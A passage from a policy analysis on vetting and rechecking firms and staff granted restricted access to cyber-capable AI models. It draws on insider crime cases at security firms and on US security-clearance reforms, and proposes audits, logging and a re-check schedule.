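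This arrangement combines the employer's knowledge of who needs access with the government's power to look into records that the employer can't see. An AI developer has no such power, but it could copy part of the arrangement by letting the firm nominate users and then running its own identity and sanctions check on each. At an assumed $2 each, checks on all 37,500 users in the earlier example would cost $75,000. They would help the developer recognise people it had banned, but would do little about employees who turn to crime under their own names. They would also give Persona many more passports to protect.

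### Making an organisation answer for its users

OpenAI's addendum puts most of the legal risk on the customer, who is responsible for everything that happens through its approved accounts and keys. If the customer breaks the terms and a third party makes a successful claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. Government bodies that can't legally accept this are exempt. Unlimited liability gives a bank or a large consultancy a serious reason to choose users carefully. It gives less reason to a company with only $20,000, which can lose at most that amount, or to a front company, which can close to avoid paying.

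Neither developer's published terms describe routine audits of how customers choose their users. An audit could be small. If eight of an organisation's 75 users don't belong to the named team, checking ten users at random will find at least one of the eight about 70% of the time, and checking 20 will do so about 93% of the time. The developer would have to contact the selected users directly and confirm their jobs through somebody other than the administrator. It should also review what any wrongly admitted users did before it found them, as Symantec's handling of Certsuperior shows.

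The developer then has to decide whether one user's misconduct should end the whole organisation's access. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its users' conduct. The White House had Anthropic revoke SK Telecom's access to Mythos over alleged ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which cites Wired. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, had only just joined.

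Collective suspension encourages firms to supervise each other's requests for access, but it also gives them a reason to hide misuse. Suppose access is worth $400,000 to a firm, the developer has a 30% chance of discovering an incident unaided, and discovery would cost the firm its access plus $200,000 in legal costs. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $180,000. A firm that cares only about money will report only if it thinks the chance of suspension after reporting is below 45%. A developer that wants to hear about incidents should say in advance that it will normally remove only the person responsible when the firm reports promptly. It could keep suspension of the whole firm for concealment or repeated failures.

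Staff who leave are a more ordinary problem. A firm with 60 users and 20% annual turnover has 12 leavers a year. If its administrator takes a month on average to remove them, about one former employee has access at any given time. Single sign-on makes removal much easier because staff reach all their work services through one company login, and the firm only has to disable that login. Anthropic requires single sign-on for Specialized Access but not for Red Team Access.

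### A 60-person testing firm with subcontractors

A hypothetical testing firm has 60 employees, 42 of whom are testers. It also uses two freelancers and four testers from a smaller company. It has a CREST accreditation and wants Red Team Access from Anthropic.

1. **Approval.** One of the firm's account administrators applies for internal use. Once Anthropic has approved that, the firm applies again for its penetration testing service, because nearly all its work is for clients. If it also sells a separate service that imitates phishing attacks, that needs another application.
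2. **Users.** The administrator creates a workspace for the 42 testers. Three administrators who don't test bring the total to 45 seats. The limit of 75 would leave room for the receptionist and all six subcontractors, so only the firm's promise about the named team keeps them out.
3. **The smaller company.** Anthropic says an outside testing firm should apply for itself. Until it has approval, its four testers can work on the parts of the job that don't require Claude. Sharing a login would be quicker, but Anthropic would have verified neither the company nor its testers.
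4. **The freelancers.** As individuals they can apply only for Defense Access. The firm might argue that they belong to its own team if it gives them company accounts and laptops and runs background checks. Anthropic's terms don't clearly settle this, and OpenAI's addendum refers to "personnel" without defining it, so the firm should get an answer in writing before adding them.
5. **Each job.** The firm records the client's permission, the systems it covers, the dates and the testers assigned. If Anthropic asks about an exploit written on a Tuesday, the firm can then match the session to a contract.
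6. **Departures.** When a tester resigns, the firm disables the company account, removes the person from the workspace and collects the laptop and hardware key on their last day. Any freelancer's access ends on the date in the contract unless a manager renews it.

One of the 42 testers could sign in on a company laptop and let a freelancer use it for an evening to finish a report. None of the software limits would stop this, because the number of seats stays the same, the login is genuine and the work is for a real client. The firm would probably find out only if a colleague mentioned it or somebody noticed that the tester was on leave that day.

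## Insiders at vetted firms

Some employees of respectable security firms have committed serious crimes, and the checks described so far would probably have approved them. The most detailed evidence comes from two sets of American court cases. None of the known cases involved a restricted AI model, so they are better evidence of how insiders behave than of what AI would add.

### Ransom negotiators who helped the attackers

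Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The BlackCat group, also called ALPHV, let outsiders use its ransomware in return for 20% of each ransom. In 2023 three of those outsiders worked for companies that help ransomware victims. Ryan Goldberg was a director of incident response at Sygnia, and Angelo Martino and Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for clients of DigitalMint.

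Martino also betrayed his own clients. He admitted the details in the *Factual Proffer* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2026), a statement of facts agreed with prosecutors. From April 2023, he negotiated with attackers in one chat, which his employer and the client could read, while advising the attackers in another. When a hospitality company hired DigitalMint, he told the attackers that the company's insurer was approving only small amounts, and told them to "keep denying our offers" until he learned the maximum. In the official chat, he pleaded that $17 million would put the client out of business. The client paid about $16.5 million. Five clients paid roughly $75 million in total, and the attackers gave Martino a share.

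In May 2023 Martino also obtained a BlackCat account, which he shared with Martin and Goldberg. The *Indictment* (2025) of those two men lists five victims between May and November, including a doctor's office and a drone manufacturer. The only victim that paid was a medical device company, which sent them about $1.27 million.

Money was the main motive. According to CyberScoop, Goldberg told the FBI that he wanted to get out of debt and that his share was $200,000. Martino bought two houses, a boat and a food truck.

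Martin kept up a good professional reputation. In May 2024 he spoke about negotiating ransoms at a technology law conference, according to Breached.company's *The Shocking Case That’s Rocking the Cybersecurity Industry*. Anthropic would count such a talk in favour of an in-house red team.

The FBI searched Martino's home on 3 April 2025, two years after he began helping the attackers. Unnamed sources say a wider law enforcement operation exposed him, according to The Insurer's *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations*. DigitalMint says it suspended his access the day it learned of the investigation in April 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware incident responder gave info to BlackCat cybercriminals during negotiations, DOJ alleges*.

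Goldberg confessed in June 2025 and flew to Paris ten days later. The FBI tracked him through ten countries before his arrest in Mexico City, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. In April 2026, Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison. In July, Martino received 70 months, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

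DigitalMint claims that both of its employees had ties to ransomware schemes before it hired them. This account serves the company's interests, but the court record partly supports it. According to the facts Martino agreed to, the three men's attacks began in about 2022, and the Justice Department says Martin joined DigitalMint after the conspiracy had begun.

### The manager who oversaw the search for a thief

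Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, sells exploits to the American government and its allies. Peter Williams had worked for one of its predecessor companies since at least 2016. Before that he worked at the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, where his team looked for hidden flaws in products that protected classified networks.

In April 2022 Williams contacted Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker, under the name John Taylor. He sold it eight of Trenchant's hacking tools over the next three years. The contracts were worth more than $4 million, of which he collected about $1.3 million, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams carried the tools out on a portable drive.

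His lawyer blamed depression, burnout and money worries. Prosecutors pointed out that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same period and spent heavily on holidays, cars and jewellery. Both accounts could be true, but an income check would have shown a highly paid executive with little need to steal.

In October 2024 Trenchant promoted Williams to general manager. The same month it learned that a foreign broker had some of its code, and it put Williams in charge of the investigator. The inquiry found no break-in, only that a former employee had improperly gone online from an isolated device, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). Trenchant also fired a developer it reportedly suspected of leaking Chrome exploits. The developer denied it and said he worked only on iPhones.

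Williams agreed to sell an eighth tool for $500,000 in June 2025, while the FBI was investigating. Days after delivering it, he met agents and explained how an insider could most easily have taken the code. He later admitted he had used that method himself. The agents confronted him in August with his contracts and payment records.

In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. He admitted costing his employer $35 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Zero Day reported that in May the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, on top of an earlier $1.3 million.

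### CrowdStrike and Huntress

CrowdStrike, a large American security company, fired an insider in October 2025 for sharing pictures of their computer screen. The public found out in November, when a criminal group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted the images on Telegram. The images included a page of links to internal services, according to Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* (2025).

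The hackers said they had agreed to pay the insider $25,000, according to BleepingComputer's *CrowdStrike catches insider feeding information to hackers* (2025). They also said they received login cookies, small files that keep a user signed in, but that CrowdStrike had already cut off the insider's access. CrowdStrike says it identified the insider through its own investigation and that nobody breached its systems. It referred the case to the police, but no charges have become public.

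CrowdStrike hasn't disclosed the insider's job or qualifications, how long the sharing lasted, or whether the person was an employee or a contractor. The hackers claim they paid the insider, which would be a plausible motive. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists the case among the group's attempts to recruit insiders.

In a newer case, still in dispute, a former analyst at the security company Huntress alleged in mid-2026 that a current employee had told a ransomware operator about police inquiries and passed on screenshots with agents' names. Huntress's chief executive called the employee's conduct "poor judgment" but said the company had found nothing illegal, according to SC Media's *Huntress CEO addresses insider threat claims amid employee-cybercriminal communication* (2026). Researchers who study criminals often have to talk to them, so contact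 alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing, but passing on agents' names, if it happened, would be much harder to defend.

### Research on insiders, and the people it misses

CERT, a security research division at Carnegie Mellon University, has the best-known collection of insider cases, with thousands of incidents gathered largely from court records and news reports. It separates sabotage of an employer's computers, theft of intellectual property, and fraud, because the motives and warning signs differ.

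- **Sabotage.** CERT and the US Secret Service examined 49 cases in a 2005 study. Revenge was the usual motive, and most of the insiders had behaved in ways that worried colleagues. In 59% of cases the insider had already left the organisation.
- **Theft of intellectual property.** The thief is often a scientist, engineer or salesperson who takes the material shortly before moving to a new job.
- **Fraud.** The usual motive is money. In a 2012 study of fraud in US financial firms, CERT found that almost 32 months passed on average between the start of a fraud and its detection. Managers' frauds lasted longer than those of other staff.

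Williams stole intellectual property, but his case looks more like fraud because he wanted money, stayed in his job and went undetected for years. A firm that watched only for angry employees and recent resignations would have missed him, and probably Martino too.

Studies like these can describe only the insiders who were caught. To use invented figures, suppose 50 insiders are openly resentful and 50 are quiet, and employers catch 40% of the resentful ones but only 10% of the quiet ones. The known cases would be 20 resentful people and 5 quiet ones. A researcher would conclude that 80% of insiders are resentful, when the true share is 50%.

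Cases also don't show how common a warning sign is among honest staff. Debt appears in Goldberg's confession, but many people in debt never attack anybody.

Nobody knows what share of security staff commit such crimes. Employers can dismiss people quietly, and the public might never have heard about the CrowdStrike insider if the hackers hadn't posted the images. There is also no complete register of security workers from which to calculate a rate. Any count will understate recent crimes because insiders can go undetected for years, as Martino and Williams each did for at least two.

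Security staff could be more honest than average, since many employers screen them, or less honest, since they have the skills to commit crimes and sometimes meet criminals at work. Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, told The Record that access to criminals' tools will be a "huge temptation" for a small number of people in the industry. His view is plausible, but it doesn't measure how honest security staff are.

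### What a background check covers

For its higher tiers, Anthropic accepts an organisation's word that it runs background checks, and its help page doesn't define "background check". A check might cover a person's identity, criminal record, past jobs, qualifications and sometimes credit history, but a firm that searched only for convictions could probably say truthfully that it runs background checks.

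Incident response falls under Defense Access, which doesn't require this attestation. A firm like Sygnia or DigitalMint could therefore get access for that work without checking its staff.

The results also depend on the country:

- **United States.** Screening companies search court records, often county by county. Federal law lets them report convictions of any age but generally not arrests more than seven years old.
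- **England and Wales.** Any employer can ask for a basic check, but it leaves out most prison sentences of up to four years once four years have passed since the sentence ended.
- **Germany.** An applicant requests a certificate from the Federal Office of Justice. It usually leaves out a first conviction if the penalty was a small fine, and employers may ask for it only when it is relevant to the job.

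A company with staff in all three countries could attest that it runs background checks, even though the checks reveal quite different things in each country. A check can also describe the wrong person. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged 14 people over a scheme in which North Korean remote workers used stolen identities at 70 American employers (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*).

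The bigger problem is that first offenders have no record to find. The Justice Department's announcements mention no earlier convictions for Williams or the three BlackCat attackers. Williams began selling exploits in April 2022 and pleaded guilty in October 2025, so a criminal record check could have found nothing during those three and a half years. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty more than two years after their first known attack.

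In CERT's 2005 study, 30% of the saboteurs had been arrested before. By common estimates, about a third of American adults have an arrest on record, so even a check that revealed every arrest would have done little to distinguish those saboteurs from everyone else.

Background checks are still worth running. They can stop a firm from hiring a convicted extortionist, and contacting past employers can expose an invented work history. From 2026 on, a criminal record search should also find all four of these men, at least in the United States.

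### What an insider would gain from restricted AI

Insiders already have skills and tools. The three negotiators and responders could break into networks themselves, and BlackCat supplied them with ransomware and a website for collecting payments. A restricted model might have helped them get into more companies, or better-defended ones. Four of their five known victims refused to pay, and the model wouldn't have made the victims more willing.

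Somebody like Williams could gain much more with access to a model that writes exploits. Williams could sell only what his colleagues had built, and the FBI's investigation began after Trenchant's code turned up with a foreign broker. An employee with such a model could look for new flaws and sell those instead. Nothing would be missing from the employer's files, and a buyer might not be able to trace the exploit to the firm. Operation Zero agreed to pay Williams $2 million for a single tool, so even one good finding could be worth the risk.

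Using a named account puts the insider at risk because it leaves a record. Investigators found that Goldberg had searched the internet for a victim's name about six days before the attack, but only after they had seized his devices. If an exploit for an obscure flaw appeared in an attack, an AI developer that stored sessions could search for every account that had worked on that flaw, even before anybody had a suspect.

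Suppose, to use invented figures, that access to a restricted model would raise an insider's chance of collecting $200,000 from 20% to 50%, for an average gain of $60,000. If the stored sessions also raised the chance of conviction by 15 percentage points, and a conviction cost the insider $1 million in lost earnings, the average loss would be $150,000. An insider who weighed the two would do better with a weaker downloadable model that leaves no record with a provider.

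Logging deters insiders only if they judge the odds of being caught sensibly. Williams sold a tool while the FBI was investigating the theft and finished buying a $1.5 million house days before his interview, so a log may not have deterred him.

Investigating an insider also depends on who keeps the record. Organisations with an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without any data retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Both options protect confidential work but make it harder for Anthropic to investigate an insider, especially one who administers the storage systems.

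### Which controls would have shortened each case

The table gives a judgement of how much four common controls would have helped.

| Control | BlackCat | Trenchant | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second person must approve sensitive actions | Little | Might have stopped the first theft, in April 2022 | Little, since a photo of a screen needs no approval |
| Separate workspaces | Some protection for clients' secrets, none for other victims | Less code within Williams's reach | Fewer pages to photograph |
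| Logs that the user can't alter, read by somebody independent | Might have revealed the second chat | Could have saved up to ten months after the FBI's warning, and perhaps much more | Unknown, because CrowdStrike hasn't explained how it found the insider |
| Prompt removal | None, since the known attacks had ended 17 months earlier | None, because Trenchant removed the wrong person | Apparently stopped the hackers from using the login cookies |

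**Two-person approval** would have helped most at Trenchant, if the software had blocked copying an exploit to a drive until a second person approved. That person would have needed to be outside Williams's chain of command, since a subordinate might not have refused him.

It would have been less effective at DigitalMint. Martino told the attackers that he was working on the hospitality company's case with a team member and would sign in to the secret chat when he could. DigitalMint also employed two of the conspirators, Martino and Martin. If it had ten negotiators and paired them at random, Martino would have worked with Martin one time in nine. But if negotiators could choose their partners, the two could always have approved each other's work.

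An AI programme could apply this control to exploit development. One employee would register the client's permission and the systems it covers, and another would run the session. Anthropic currently relies on an in-house red team's own statement that somebody approves each test.

**Separate workspaces** limit what one person can take. Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all the data and activity on Trenchant's secure network. A general manager may need to know which exploits the company owns but not need to copy them. DigitalMint could have kept clients' insurance limits from its negotiators, but that would have been only a partial defence, because Martino also told the attackers to look for the policy in the data they had stolen.

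Anthropic advises organisations to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account and to give access to exploit development only to staff who need it. On its Team plan, approval covers every user, so customers can't divide access this way, but they are limited to Defense Access.

Logs are useful only if someone independent reviews them. Williams could view Trenchant's logs, though there is no public evidence that he changed them. The more obvious failure was that he oversaw the inquiry into the stolen code. An outside investigator who began by listing everyone able to copy the code would have included Williams from the first day.

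DigitalMint now requires its staff to negotiate on platforms that keep records for auditors, and one of its founders oversees every case. These measures could expose a second chat on the same platform, but not messages from a personal phone. DigitalMint says the BlackCat attacks took place outside its systems.

**Removing access quickly** limits further damage once a firm has identified the person responsible. None of the known offenders was a former employee still using an old account, so these cases are weak evidence of how much removing leavers' access would help. CERT's sabotage cases are better evidence that it would, since most of those insiders had already left.

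AI developers should also be careful about whom they warn. If a developer notices suspicious sessions and tells only the account's administrator, it may be telling the person responsible, much as Trenchant did when it put Williams in charge of the inquiry. When it approves a firm, the developer could ask for a second contact, such as the head of the legal department, who has no access to the model and doesn't report to the administrator.

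## Checking again after approval: lessons from security clearances

Peter Williams and the BlackCat negotiators held trusted jobs for years while committing their crimes, and a check made only at the start would have missed those crimes. Honest firms also change when they get new owners or take on new work. The US government has decades of experience rechecking people because millions of its staff and contractors hold security clearances, which make them eligible to see classified information.

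### How somebody gets a clearance

Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide from the research institute RAND, describe the main steps:

1. **Sponsorship.** A government agency or an approved contractor must want the person for a job that involves secrets. Nobody can apply on their own initiative.
2. **Questionnaire.** The applicant fills in a long form and may have to give fingerprints. After some quick database checks, the agency may issue an interim clearance so that the person can start work.
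3. **Investigation.** An investigator verifies the answers, searches records and, for some jobs, interviews the applicant and people who know them.
4. **Judgement.** A trained official at the sponsoring agency weighs the results against 13 guidelines.
5. **Appeal.** A refused applicant may be able to appeal. Government staff and contractors have different routes, according to *Background Investigations*, an archived government page.

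The guidelines come from Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which took effect in 2017 and gives all agencies the same criteria. Compass Rose Legal Group's *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)* and the U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines* list them by name. They fall into four rough groups:

- **Loyalty:** allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference
- **Conduct:** personal conduct, criminal conduct, sexual behaviour, outside activities
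- **Money and health:** finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions
- **Care with secrets:** handling protected information, use of computer systems

The official considers good and bad information from the person's past and present and decides whether they are "an acceptable security risk", according to *The Adjudicative Process* (2021). The guidelines don't produce a score for this decision. The document's publisher, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), carries out more than 95% of federal background investigations.

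The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) points out that a clearance alone doesn't give its holder access to any particular file. The holder also needs a job-related reason to see it, known as a need to know.

### USIS, Snowden and Alexis

Until recently, the government investigated most cleared people again only every five to ten years. Three cases from that period show different weaknesses.

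In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS, a contractor that carried out many background investigations, of passing on about 665,000 of them as complete without the required quality review in order to increase its revenue. That was roughly 40% of its cases between 2008 and 2012. The company and its parent settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million in payments they said the government owed them, so no court ruled on the accusation. An AI developer that judges its reviewers mainly by how fast they clear the queue gives them a similar incentive to skip checks.

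USIS reinvestigated Edward Snowden in 2011, two years before he gave classified NSA documents to journalists. According to press accounts of a later government review, the investigators hadn't properly checked his explanation of an earlier security violation. A better investigation might still have cleared him, since he acted out of conviction and had no criminal record. Snowden later said that he took his last job, at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, to get access to more material. His clearance moved with him, so the job change was a missed chance to ask why he wanted the new job.

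USIS had also investigated Aaron Alexis, a contractor who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. His file recorded that he had damaged a car's tyres in 2004 but left out that he had shot them. After he received a Secret clearance in 2008, police arrested him twice more, and in August 2013 he told officers in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices. His employer withdrew his access that month and restored it two days later. The government then reviewed Secret clearances only every ten years, so his next review wasn't due until about 2018. More frequent checks would have helped most in this case, because the police already had the information.

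### Continuous vetting

In 2018 the government began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Its main change is continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search records about people who already have access and send an alert when they find something concerning. According to Walsh and colleagues, the searches cover seven kinds of information: crime, links to terrorism, foreign travel, credit, unusual transactions, public records and the agency's own files. People must still update their questionnaire every five years and report worrying behaviour by themselves or colleagues.

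DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. By then 78% of the people the reform is meant to cover were enrolled, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which runs the reform. The council says everyone in national security jobs is enrolled, but only 54% of people in "public trust" jobs, which carry responsibility without access to secrets. Contractors account for about 948,000 enrolments, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026).

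The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025 says the system produces about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per 100 people each quarter. At that rate, a firm with 75 approved users would have three or four a year. Most alerts are minor. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter and rated 92% low risk, 6% medium and 2% high. That 2% is still more than 10,000 alerts. The council's figures don't show how many alerts lead to someone losing access.

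DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier than periodic reviews for high-risk jobs and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. These estimates look high, because if problems arise at random times, punctual reviews every five or ten years would find them after an average of only two and a half or five years. The difference could be due to late reviews or to optimistic estimates.

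### The programme in 2026

The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. Much of the delay comes from a computer system that the Defense Department first expected to finish in 2019. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the department had spent $2.4 billion on it and the older systems by 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. The council has postponed the end of the whole reform from 2026 to 2028.

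The government therefore retired the old check before everyone had the new one. In January 2025 the council expected to enrol all public trust staff by October, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025). The true gap may be smaller than 46%, because agencies have cut staff and are still updating their totals.

Finding problems sooner also creates more work for the people who resolve them. Czyz reports that alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in 2023 to more than 100,000 in mid-2025. Alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Contractors complain that unresolved alerts stop staff from moving to new jobs, and they want their own security officers to help resolve the alerts.

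Security alerts only help if someone acts on them. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an audit of about 20 airports, where some workers kept active badges for months despite notices that should have disqualified them. A separate inspector general's report found that dozens of immigration employees stayed in sensitive posts despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). Homeland Security officials dispute that these employees went for years without appropriate vetting.

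### Jack Teixeira, and what a developer can see

Continuous vetting also misses people whose records stay clean. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began posting classified material on Discord in 2022. The Defense Department had already enrolled its cleared staff in continuous vetting, but there is no public sign that the record checks raised an alert about him. The people around him had better evidence, because they saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022, and supervisors later caught him reading material unrelated to his job. The Air Force's inspector general found that some colleagues deliberately withheld what they knew from security officials. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

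Teixeira's case is the most relevant of the four to AI access, because the warning signs were in how he used his access. An AI developer can monitor how people use their access more easily than the government can, although it is less able to search records.

| | US government | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal, credit and travel records | Searches them automatically | Has no legal power to search them |
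| What people do with their access | Sees activity on its own networks, but loses sight of a document once it leaves | Can see every request and answer, unless the customer is exempt |
| Reports from colleagues | Requires them | Can require them by contract |
| Penalty for lying on the form | Prosecution | Loss of access, possibly a lawsuit |
| Remedy for someone wrongly removed | Formal appeal | Whatever the developer offers |

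A developer could ask users to consent to commercial background checks, but these vary by country and rarely catch first offenders. The developer would do better to improve how it monitors use of its AI.

### Who keeps the sessions, and who reads them

Anthropic keeps programme members' sessions by default, and it introduced a 30-day retention period with its Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it can't connect them. The Chinese group split its 2025 attack into innocent-looking pieces in this way.

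Keeping session records for thirty days would cover most of the hacktivist's month-long campaign, but not an insider like Williams, who sold exploits for three years. If an employee wrote an exploit in March and it appeared in an attack in June, an AI developer that had deleted the March session couldn't trace it. Keeping records longer for the tiers that allow exploit development would help investigators. It would also leave more unpatched flaws in storage for a thief to find, and researchers already object to how much these companies keep.

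Customers exempt from retention can use that exemption for internal work at any tier, because Anthropic's terms don't exclude the top one. A team that tests power grids could therefore leave no stored record.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic has been introducing in phases since autumn 2026, is a compromise. The customer can store the sessions in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software searches them for signs of misuse or stolen logins. The customer can also have its own staff review the warnings, so that nobody at Anthropic reads them. The customer then has to provide the reviewers, as Help Net Security notes in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

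This arrangement works well for a large bank, whose security team knows which tests it has authorised and has good reason to catch a thief. It works much less well when the customer is a front company, which would receive the warnings about itself, or when the insider runs the firm's security team. For exploit development, Anthropic should also send at least the most serious warnings to its own reviewers.

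In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It is unclear how well such a system can connect sessions weeks apart.

### Renewal, withdrawal and the government's part

Anthropic's programme page gives no expiry date for an approval. Software keeps checking some requirements, such as the ban on API keys at the higher tiers, but not whether a firm still has the clients, testers and owners it had when it applied.

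Anthropic can narrow a firm's access instead of withdrawing it, which is useful when the evidence is unclear. For example, it could move a firm under suspicion from Red Team Access to Defense Access for a week, which would stop the firm developing exploits but let it keep responding to a client's emergency.

The clearance system is slower but fairer to the person it removes. Anthropic's page describes no appeal against a withdrawal. A developer could give the firm a short reason and have the decision reviewed by somebody who didn't make it. The developer might have to withhold details that would help an attacker avoid detection.

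The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, which could fill the gap in records because officials can consult intelligence and police files that no company may see. Anthropic describes these reviews only as in-depth and collaborative. It doesn't explain what officials check, whether they can veto an applicant, or whether they check customers again after approval. The White House did have Anthropic revoke SK Telecom's access to Mythos, so the government's influence can continue after a customer joins.

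Applicants for this tier must also list the activities they can't carry out with Red Team Access, a requirement that works like the need-to-know rule. This is a drawback for a foreign company, which may be telling the US government how it plans to attack its own country's power grid.

### When honest work looks like an attack

Suppose that 0.1% of honest ordinary users and 80% of attackers ask a model for help moving through a network they have broken into (all figures here are invented). An attacker is then 800 times as likely as an honest user to make the request, and a developer should investigate it. Among approved red teams, perhaps 80% of honest users and 90% of attackers would make the same request. If one approved user in 1,000 is an attacker, seeing the request raises the probability that the user is an attacker from 0.1% to only about 0.11%.

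The quality of the work reveals little about the user either, because AI now supplies much of the skill. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, the automated method that a suspected state group used in 2025 has since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. Attack frameworks that anyone can download, such as PentAGI, reproduce much of it. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a government is behind an elaborate operation or that a beginner is behind a clumsy one.

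A better test is whether the target matches the permission. If a firm has registered three hospitals as clients and one of its testers starts scanning a foreign ministry's mail servers, the developer can see a problem without judging anyone's skill. This test requires firms to register each job in advance, which Anthropic's published terms don't require. A dishonest firm could register a false client, but the developer could then call the named client to check.

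Matching targets fails when the work has no visible target. An employee looking for flaws in a copy of a popular phone's software on an isolated machine makes the same requests whether they plan to report the flaws or sell them.

Reviewers also have little time. One intruder in Anthropic's report used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Homeland Security takes an average of 13 days to review an alert. A developer therefore needs software that can pause an account within minutes and a person to check the decision soon afterwards. Software that pauses accounts too readily would cut off defenders during live break-ins, when their behavior is likely to be unusual.

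### A schedule for checking again

The government now combines alerts triggered by events with a fixed update every five years. A similar combination would work for AI access, but with a much shorter interval between updates. The schedule below is a suggestion.

| Event | How the developer learns of it | What to check | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| New owner or controller | Company registry, or a duty to report within days | Ownership, sanctions, country rules | Lowest tier |
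| An approved user leaves or changes team | The firm's login system | That access has ended, and what the person did in their last weeks | Ends for that person at once |
| The account administrator leaves | Report from the firm, confirmed by a second contact | Who now chooses users | No new users |
| A new kind of work, such as testing for clients | New application, or a change in requests | Permission for that work | Old work only |
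| Unusual activity or an unregistered target | Monitoring | The job's paperwork, through someone other than the user | Paused for that account |
| Sanctions, criminal charges or a credible public report | Regular searches for the firm and its named staff | The whole approval | Depends on the evidence |
| A much more capable model joins the tier | The developer decides this itself | Whether the old evidence is still enough | Older models only |
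| Twelve months since the last full check | Calendar | Current users, recent clients, certificates, contacts | Ends if the firm doesn't reply within 30 days |

Departures are the easiest event to report automatically. In April 2026 DCSA introduced an "unenrolled" status in its system for people who lose their connection to a sponsoring organisation (DCSA, 2026). A firm that uses single sign-on could send the developer a similar signal whenever it closes an employee's account.

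Changes of owner are harder to detect, because no public register records who owns most private American companies. If a firm is sold at a random time and nobody reports it, an annual check will discover the sale after six months on average. A contract that ends access automatically after an unreported sale would give honest firms a reason to remember to report it. A hostile buyer would still keep quiet, so the developer should also ask the firm's second contact about ownership, perhaps every three months for the tiers that allow exploit development.

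The annual check need not take much staff time. If a reviewer spent three hours on each of 500 organisations, the total would be 1,500 hours, a little less than one person's working year. The developer should start with the firms it approved when it was busiest, since its reviewers are most likely to have rushed those.
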